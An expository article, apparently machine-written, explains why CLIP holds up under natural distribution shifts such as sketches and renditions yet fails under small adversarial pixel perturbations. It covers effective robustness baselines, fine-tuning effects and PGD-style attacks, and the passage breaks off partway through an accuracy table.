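# Why CLIP resists natural distribution shift yet collapses under adversarial perturbation

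## CLIP and the two kinds of robustness

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two neural networks turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors. Earlier image classifiers mostly learned a fixed list of categories from pictures labeled by people. CLIP learned from about 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web, and it can sort pictures into categories that its developers never listed.

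A classifier is robust if its accuracy holds up when its input changes. Research on image classifiers deals with two kinds of change. Under natural distribution shift, the test images come from a different source or have a different style than the training images (sketches instead of photographs, for example), but nobody has tampered with them. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an ordinary image, often too small to see, that someone has computed to make the classifier err.

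### The two encoders and the training loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CLIP and its training method. The image encoder is either a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which splits the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer like those in language models. CLIP scales both output vectors to length one, so their dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

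Training proceeds in batches. Take $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, and write $u_i$ for the scaled vector of picture $i$ and $v_j$ for the scaled vector of caption $j$. The scores

$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\tau}$$

fill a square table with the true pairs on its diagonal. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that CLIP learns together with its other parameters; the smaller it is, the more a given difference in cosine counts. The loss is

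$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The left-hand logarithm contains the probability that the model assigns to caption $i$, given picture $i$, among all the captions in the batch. The right-hand one contains the probability that it assigns to picture $i$, given caption $i$, among all the pictures. The loss falls as the diagonal scores rise relative to the other scores in their rows and columns. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every picture had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. If all the scores were equal, the loss would be the natural logarithm of 32,768, about 10.4, and training lowers it from there.

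This formula has no list of classes, so anything people write about in captions can shape the vectors. It also has no term for how far $u_i$ moves when someone slightly changes the colour values of picture $i$. The loss averages over pictures roughly as they came from the web.

### Zero-shot classification

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short description of each class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and runs the descriptions through the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task. In practice, the developers averaged the vectors of 80 differently worded descriptions for each class.

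Suppose a picture of a tortoise has a cosine similarity of 0.27 to the description "a tortoise", 0.24 to "a sea turtle" and 0.19 to "a teapot". Dividing by a temperature of 0.01, the lowest value that CLIP's developers allowed, gives 27, 24 and 19. The softmax function (raise $e$ to each score, then divide by the sum) turns these into probabilities of 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. CLIP therefore assigns "tortoise" a high probability even though the top two cosine similarities differ by only 0.03. If the tortoise similarity dropped to 0.25 and the sea turtle similarity rose to 0.26, the answer would be "sea turtle" at 73%.

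The text vectors stay fixed once the descriptions are written, so *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) treats zero-shot CLIP as an ordinary image classifier whose score for class $k$ is the cosine between the image vector and text vector $k$. Any robustness test for standard classifiers applies to it unchanged. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer convolutional network) trained on ImageNet's labels.

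### ImageNet and its shifted test sets

Nearly every measurement here starts from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in general use, which has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and paid online workers checked that each one showed the right object. A standard ImageNet model is a classifier trained only on the labelled training images. Its "ImageNet accuracy" usually means its accuracy on the validation images.

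Five other test sets keep some or all of ImageNet's classes but take their pictures from elsewhere. ImageNetV2 has the mildest shift. To build it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could and obtained 10,000 new photographs. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these. Accuracy returned almost to its old level when they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, so the drop seems to come from slightly harder photographs rather than a new style.

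ImageNet-R tests models on a change of style. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. A standard ImageNet model has trained on very few such pictures because ImageNet's annotators were told "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) found the sketches by searching Google Images for "sketch of" and the class name. When too few remained after cleaning, they added flipped and rotated copies.

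For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and viewpoint set at random. The dataset has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the shared classes, ImageNet-trained models were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 natural photographs in 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. For dragonflies, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded 81,413 pictures and discarded those that either of two ResNet-50s classified correctly or nearly so, which left 8,925. A filter for variety reduced these to 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80 by hand. Despite the paper's title, the photographs are unaltered, and people still label about 90% of them correctly. A ResNet-50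 scores near zero on ImageNet-A by construction, so comparing another model with it exaggerates that model's advantage. But the pictures are also hard for DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection and labels only about 2% of them correctly.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary ImageNet pictures $x$ with their labels $y$, let $D'$ be a shifted distribution such as sketches, and let $f$ be a classifier. Robustness to natural shift concerns the quantity

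$$\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[f(x)=y\big],$$

the average accuracy on pictures from the other distribution. Adversarial robustness concerns

$$\mathrm{racc}_{\varepsilon}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big],$$

the accuracy that remains when the worst picture within a distance $\varepsilon$ replaces each original. A picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets the whole neighbourhood right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the same idea in terms of loss: for each picture take the largest loss that any allowed change can produce, then average over pictures.

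Comparing models by raw accuracy on $D'$ can mislead because models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to score higher on the shifted sets. To correct for this, Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard ImageNet model's shifted accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy. They define effective robustness as $\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_D(f))$. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues had found a nearly linear relationship, with shifted accuracy equal to 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. A standard model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should then reach about 64% on ImageNetV2. If a new model scored 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness would be almost 6 points.

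The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single colour value. A digital picture usually stores red, green and blue for each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such a file discards anything finer. With a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon = 4/255$, a red value of 120 can become any whole number from 116 to 124. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and all of them may change at once. With nine possible settings for each value, the number of pictures within the budget has more than 143,000 digits.

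High accuracy on shifted pictures therefore does not imply high worst-case accuracy. If only a few of the perturbations within the budget flip the label of each photograph or sketch, a camera or an artist will almost never produce one of them. The average accuracy over $D'$ could then be 100% while the worst-case accuracy is 0%.

Worst-case accuracy does not guarantee natural robustness either. Wang and colleagues point out that photographs tend to show sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. A classifier that told the two apart only by how blue the background is would have worst-case accuracy nearly as good as its ordinary accuracy, because a perturbation of 4/255 moves the average colour by at most 4 steps out of 255, too little to turn water into sand. But it could only guess on a black-and-white sketch. The sketch lies far outside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around any colour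 photograph, so accuracy inside the ball does not guarantee accuracy on the sketch.

Real networks show something similar. Adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures perturbed to maximise its current loss, raises worst-case accuracy, but it did not improve accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error of 68.6% there for a network adversarially trained at 4/255, against 63.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarially trained network was also much worse on ordinary photographs of the same classes (25.1% error against 7.9%), and it lost fewer points in going from photographs to renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A.

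### Searching for the worst picture

Nobody can check every picture within the budget, so researchers search for one that the model misclassifies. They use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether to raise or lower each colour value to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, changing every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Kurakin and colleagues, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), took many small steps instead, changing each value by 1 out of 255 at a time and clipping the result to keep it within the budget.

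Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

usually from a random starting point within the budget. Here $L$ is the classifier's loss on the true label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any value that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted one. Take the red value of 120 again, with a budget of 4 steps and $\alpha$ of 1 step. If the search starts at 122 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 123, then 124, and then stays there, because the projection turns 125 back into 124. The same thing happens to all 150,528 values in parallel. For zero-shot CLIP the loss comes from the class probabilities, and the gradient passes through the image encoder only. In the tortoise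 example, each step would push the image vector away from the tortoise description and towards the sea turtle or the teapot.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures and found many separate maxima, nearly all with about the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their pictures were small (handwritten digits and 32-by-32 photographs), and they could not exclude isolated maxima with a far higher loss. If PGD finds no adversarial example near a picture, one may therefore still exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. The measurement cannot be too low, because every perturbation counted against the model does change its label. A measured robust accuracy of zero is therefore exact, even if the search is poor.

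CLIP can be far more robust than a standard classifier to natural distribution shift without being more robust to adversarial perturbation. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports that a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder labelled 60.5% of ImageNet-R correctly, compared with 35% for a standard ResNet-50. On ImageNet itself, iterative attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 reduced both models' accuracy to about zero. Why does training that helps a model recognise objects in tattoos and embroidery give it no protection against such small changes?

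## How much CLIP gains on natural distribution shift

The size of CLIP's advantage on shifted images depends on which model it is compared with and how one adjusts for standard accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al.) gives an example with two hypothetical classifiers. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher shifted accuracy, but it lost 14 points where the first lost only 5. Its one-point lead may come from being better at classifying images in general. Effective robustness corrects for this by subtracting a baseline $\beta$, the shifted accuracy of a typical standard ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so the result depends heavily on how one fits $\beta$.

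### Fitting the baseline

Taori and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to 78 standard models, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to EfficientNet (2019). They first put both accuracies on a logit scale, where the points fall close to a straight line:

$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Expit is the inverse of logit, and linear regression gives $w$ and $b$. On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. A straight line in raw percentages works well enough over the range of most models but has to fail at the ends. For example, the line Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2 predicts negative accuracy for any model below 18% on ImageNet. For test sets that cover only some ImageNet classes, such as ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, $x$ is the accuracy on those classes alone.

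The fit is very close for ImageNetV2 (an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding) and looser for ObjectNet (0.95). *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis with more than 3,000 trained models and many other datasets. It used the probit scale, which replaces logit with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and gives similar results. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the $R^2$ was 0.996 over 219 models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper also varied model size, training time and the amount of training data. Each change moved models along the line but not off it, and even nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the same line as deep networks. The main argument for the measure is that the usual ways of improving a classifier leave its effective robustness at zero, so a model well above the line has something unusual about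 it.

The line is an empirical regularity and does not always hold. Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue slides from a new hospital and found almost no relationship between accuracy there and accuracy on the familiar hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the correlation negative.

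ImageNet-A is another exception because its makers used a ResNet-50 to select the pictures. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 score near chance, while above its accuracy each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two line segments that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy.

Before CLIP, large deviations from the baseline were rare. Taori and colleagues collected 204 models, and among those with at least a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. On ImageNet-R, models trained on extra data reached up to 29.1 points, although that data may have contained renditions. One adversarially trained network with special denoising layers reached 22.7 points, and its plain accuracy on ImageNet-R was 5.7 points higher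 than its ordinary counterpart's. So adversarial training sometimes helps with renditions, although the network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got worse at them.

### CLIP and a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al.) compares its best CLIP model, a large Vision Transformer, with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

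| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The two models tie on ImageNet, so the ResNet-101 can serve as the baseline. We can check this on ImageNetV2, where the line found by Recht and colleagues predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% for a standard model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. The ResNet-101 scores 64.3%. Measured against the line, CLIP's effective robustness is 70.1 − 64.4 = 5.7 points, which is almost the same as the difference in the table and nearly three times the earlier record of 2.1 points. CLIP loses 6.1 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, about half the 11.9 points that the ResNet-101 loses.

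CLIP's 74-point lead over a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of CLIP's robustness, because the lead depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. The ResNet-101 scores 76.2% on ImageNet, right where standard models' accuracy on ImageNet-A starts to rise steeply. A Vision Transformer with a slightly higher ImageNet score of 78.7% reaches 33.6% on ImageNet-A.

CLIP's text encoder helped it somewhat on ObjectNet. A standard model can only choose among ImageNet's class names, but CLIP can use descriptions based on the names that ObjectNet's makers chose, which raised its accuracy from 70.0% to 72.3%. This flexibility helped much more on two sets of video frames that Radford and colleagues included in their averages. Those sets have broad classes such as "person", for which an ImageNet model has to pool its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver.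 Writing a new description for each class added 26.9 points on one set and 8.3 on the other. Averaged over all seven shifted sets, the gain was about 5 points, so it explains only a small part of CLIP's lead.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have neither problem, because nobody selected their pictures to fool a ResNet and CLIP classified them with ImageNet's own class names. CLIP's leads of 51 and 35 points on these two sets are the best evidence that it handles changes of style better than standard models do.

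### The same architecture on both sides

The comparison above is between a large transformer and a convolutional network. The RoZ benchmark of Wang and colleagues instead compares four of CLIP's image encoders with standard models of the same architecture. This removes the difference in architecture but introduces one in ImageNet accuracy, where the CLIP models score 14 to 17 points lower.

| Test set | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Standard ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
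|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| ObjectNet | 35.8 | 39.8 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

ViT-B/16 is a mid-sized Vision Transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The CLIP ResNet-50 is 16 points less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, but 25 points more accurate on the renditions in ImageNet-R. It even labels ImageNet-R slightly more accurately than ImageNet. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes the task easier, but the standard ResNet-50 has the same advantage and still loses more than half of its accuracy.

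Elsewhere CLIP's lead in raw accuracy is small or absent. Both CLIP models trail on ImageNetV2. In Wang and colleagues' table, the CLIP ViT-B/16 also trails slightly on ImageNet-A and both sets of video frames, although they describe ImageNetV2 as the only exception.

The CLIP ResNet-50 scores 59.9% on ImageNet and 52.6% on ImageNetV2. The linear fit from Recht and colleagues predicts about 46% on ImageNetV2 for a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points. Its ImageNetV2 accuracy is still 10 points below that of the ordinary ResNet-50, which makes the ordinary model the better choice for photographs like these.

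### Gaining robustness by guessing

Random guessing can also raise a model's effective robustness. If the standard ResNet-50 answers at random on 21% of all pictures, its ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.1% to 59.9%, the same as the CLIP ResNet-50's, and its ImageNetV2 accuracy falls from 62.7% to about 49.3%. That is about 3 points above the 46% that the baseline predicts for a model with 59.9% ImageNet accuracy, or about half of CLIP's surplus.

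The trick works because random answers move both accuracies in a straight line towards the point where the model only guesses, and the baseline runs below that line over most of its length. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), a study of how CLIP's training data affects its robustness, cites earlier work in which the trend lines of very different groups of models all met at the random-guess point. The vertical distance between two trend lines must therefore shrink as models get weaker, and it also shrinks near 100% accuracy. Five points of effective robustness at 60% ImageNet accuracy are therefore not equivalent to five points at 85%.

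Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second number, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. They ask for both numbers to be positive. Random answers fail the test because they lower the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by about 13 points. They would also lower its ImageNet-R accuracy from 35% to about 28%, while the CLIP ResNet-50 scores 60.5%. The objection is a good reason to distrust a gain of a few points on ImageNetV2, but it cannot explain CLIP's results on ImageNet-R.

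### Baselines for models with other training data

A more serious objection concerns the choice of ImageNet as the reference. Standard models are trained and tested on ImageNet images, while CLIP takes the same test without having been trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the reference test instead uses the kind of data CLIP models are trained on.

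Researchers trained small CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures, and built a test set from the same source by matching captions to ImageNet class names. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models, which made them look more robust. When they plotted it against accuracy on the YFCC test set instead, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models. Each group looked more robust when the baseline used the other group's test set, because a model scores lower on a test set unlike its training data, and the baseline then predicts a lower score for it on ImageNetV2.

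Shi and colleagues propose a baseline with two ordinary accuracies, $x$ on ImageNet and $y$ on a test set drawn from the other training source:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

This is a plane instead of a line, fitted to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million captioned pictures from the web collection LAION, or on mixtures of the two. For ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained little of the variation between these models ($R^2$ of 0.22), and the two accuracies together explained nearly all of it (0.98). With the plane in place of the line, the average effective robustness of the LAION models over four shifted sets fell from 5.96 points to zero.

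That zero is partly a product of the fit, because the LAION models helped determine the plane and a regression balances its errors around the points it fits. For a better test, Shi and colleagues used models that played no part in the fit, which were larger CLIP models trained on LAION by OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. Measured against the line, these had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points, with 39.8 on ImageNet-R and 38.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. Measured against the plane, the average was 1.3 points, with 7.5 on ImageNet-R, about a fifth of the earlier figure, and −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch.

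Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. Their conclusion is right as a comparison of how much CLIP gets out of its training data with how much a classifier gets out of ImageNet, but it does not lower CLIP's accuracy on images such as embroidery. The old baseline is still the better guide for choosing between CLIP and a classifier that is equally accurate on ordinary photographs, and it favours CLIP for recognising drawings.

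The two-set baseline also assumes that the two ordinary test sets resemble each other much more than they resemble the shifted sets. This may not hold, because LAION pictures come from the open web and may include the styles that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test. Accuracy on a LAION test set would then partly measure skill with renditions, and controlling for it would remove some of the effect one wants to measure. Shi and colleagues themselves note that such overlap is possible. Their method also requires the training data, so they could not apply it to OpenAI's CLIP models, whose 400 million training pairs are private.

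### Misleading backgrounds and names

Radford and colleagues had reason to expect a zero-shot model to be more robust than a classifier trained on ImageNet, which can exploit coincidences that hold only in ImageNet. A zero-shot model never trains on ImageNet, so it cannot learn them. They added in a footnote that such a model can still exploit any coincidence that its own training data shares with the test set.

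Backgrounds are one such coincidence. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset that shows waterbirds and landbirds against both water and land backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The birds were the same in both settings, so the background must have caused the drop.

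The CounterAnimal dataset tests for the same weakness in ordinary photographs, and was designed to expose biases of CLIP models that ImageNet had not revealed. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the photographs come from the nature-observation app iNaturalist and show 45 kinds of animal that are also ImageNet classes. One part of the dataset shows each animal in its usual surroundings, and the other shows it somewhere uncommon, such as a polar bear on grass.

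A lower score on the uncommon part is weaker evidence than the Waterbirds result, because the two parts contain different photographs of different animals, and an animal in an odd place may also be smaller in the frame or half hidden. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that accuracy can fall for reasons other than reliance on the background, and can be high even when a model isn't attending to the animal. Its method estimates which regions of a picture a prediction depends on. In one example, CLIP relies on the surrounding water to identify a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, and an accuracy score would count the answer as correct.

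*From What to How* (2025) examined parts of CLIP's internal representation that contributed more than expected to confident predictions, and found over 220 failure cases. CLIP was more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers, but did significantly worse with ambiguous class names and with text inside the picture. For example, the word "crane" names both a bird and a machine, which isn't a problem for a classifier trained on numbered labels. Larger CLIP models did better throughout.

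### What fine-tuning on ImageNet takes away

If CLIP is robust because it never learned ImageNet's peculiarities, then training it on ImageNet should make it less robust. The smallest such change is to keep the image encoder fixed and train only a linear classifier on its vectors. Radford and colleagues did this with the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with about three years of progress in the field. In *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, OpenAI compares the effect to a student passing an exam by studying only past papers. Average accuracy on the seven shifted sets did not improve. It rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

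Effective robustness fell even where accuracy rose. The new classifier scored 75.9% on ImageNetV2, while the fitted line from Recht and colleagues predicts 74.6% for a standard model that scores 85.4% on ImageNet. The difference shrank from 5.7 points to 1.3, about what the best earlier models trained on extra data had achieved.

CLIP still has a clear advantage on renditions after full supervision, so Radford and colleagues' statement that the benefit is "almost entirely gone" is too strong for those images. The refitted CLIP labelled 84.2% of ImageNet-R and 57.4% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, compared with 50.9% and 38.1% for the standard ViT-B/16 in the RoZ table, which has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

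Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found the same split in other models in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They took image classifiers that Google had trained on JFT, its internal collection of 300 million pictures, and measured effective robustness after every pass through ImageNet. It rose, peaked partway through and then declined, while accuracy on both ordinary and shifted pictures kept improving. By the end, no effective robustness remained on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never showed significant effective robustness. Changing the learning rate, the loss or the number of trainable layers did not change this pattern, and none of the remedies they tried kept effective robustness high at high accuracy.

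They also tested a JFT classifier without any ImageNet training, by matching JFT's labels to ImageNet's classes. It had as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. So a model can match CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 without a text encoder. This fits the finding in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) that models trained on captions and models trained on labels follow about the same trend when they learn from the same images.

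How much robustness CLIP loses in fine-tuning depends on the method. Radford and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on only 16 examples per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning across six training domains. Linear classifiers did worst, with 61% robustness on shifted data against 73% for training the whole network, and the other methods differed little. Andreassen and colleagues measured a decline in CLIP's surplus over a baseline, which these percentages do not measure, so the results do not contradict each other. The percentages do suggest that the linear-classifier results overstate how much robustness is lost in fine-tuning generally.

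There is also a cheap partial remedy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune CLIP in the usual way and then average the weights of the original and the fine-tuned network, number by number:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks works because the second started from the first, and accuracy stays high all along the straight path between them. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce one that does no better than chance. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, Wortsman and colleagues gained 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods on the five shifted sets and 1.6 points on ImageNet. The averaged models also beat zero-shot CLIP on the shifted sets by 1 to 9 points.

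Shi and colleagues tried the method on their own small LAION models. Against the two-set baseline, the averaged models had 4.7 points of effective robustness and the ordinarily fine-tuned ones had 2.0. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a network whose weights are the average of two other networks' weights.

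## How small a perturbation defeats CLIP

Zero-shot CLIP keeps most of its accuracy when tested on paintings instead of photographs. But an adversarial perturbation that changes each colour value by one or two steps out of 255 eliminates almost all of its accuracy, whether the original image is a photograph, a painting or a sketch.

### Attacking a zero-shot classifier

Only the image vector $u$ can move during an attack, because the text vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ stay fixed. Write $z_k=u\cdot v_k/\tau$ for the score of class $k$, $p_k$ for its probability and $L=-\log p_y$ for the loss on the true class $y$. Differentiating with respect to the image vector gives

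$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{k}p_k v_k-v_y\Big).$$

An attack follows this gradient, which weights each wrong description by its current probability. In the tortoise example, with a temperature of 0.01, the gradient is about 4.74 times the sea turtle vector plus 0.03 times the teapot vector, minus 4.77 times the tortoise vector. It therefore points almost entirely away from "tortoise" and toward "sea turtle". Backpropagation through the image encoder then gives the gradient for the pixels, which PGD uses to adjust them.

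In a targeted attack, the attacker instead picks a wrong class in advance and lowers the loss on it. Fort tried this on CLIP in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* in January 2021, a week after OpenAI presented the model. CLIP labelled 87.37% of CIFAR-10 correctly with no training on it. Fewer than 100 gradient steps typically raised the chosen class's probability above 90%, and the altered images still looked much like the originals. Fort did not limit the size of the perturbation, so the experiment showed that adversarial images for CLIP are easy to find, but not how small the change can be.

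Fort also tested whether changing the class names would undo the attack, and mostly it did not. When Fort replaced the names with near-synonyms, an airplane image altered to read as "frog" was classified as "toad". Another airplane image, altered to read as "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although the attack carried over to such roundabout descriptions much less often. Fort concluded that the altered image resembles the whole concept to CLIP and that the attack does not depend on a quirk of one label. This is partly expected, because the attack moves the image vector close to the text vector for "frog", and "toad" probably has a similar text vector since people write the two words under similar pictures. Fort gave examples but no success rates, so we can't tell how often rewording would have restored the right answer.

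Later experiments also place the weakness in the image encoder. In their RoZ benchmark, Wang and colleagues replaced the prompt "A photo of a" with words that a search had found to improve ImageNet accuracy, but accuracy under iterative attack stayed at zero. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an attack that used no labels or class names and pushed the image vector as far as possible from its original position. At 4/255, the attack cut CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 0.1%.

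Schlarmann and colleagues attacked OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which use the same CLIP image encoder with different language models. LLaVA's captions scored 115.5 on ordinary images and 25.5 on images that the researchers had altered to fool OpenFlamingo. Much of the damage therefore carried over to a language model that the attack had never used.

### Accuracy at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255

Schlarmann and colleagues also measured zero-shot CLIP itself, using its large Vision Transformer (ViT-L/14) and two strong attacks of 100 steps each. Both use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The first raises the usual loss. The second raises

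$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $t$ is a chosen wrong class and $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score. The temperature cancels in this fraction. That helps when the model is nearly certain of the right class, because the gradient of the usual loss then almost vanishes. An image counts as correct only if it survives both attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent for ImageNet and six of the 13 other datasets.

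| Test set | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
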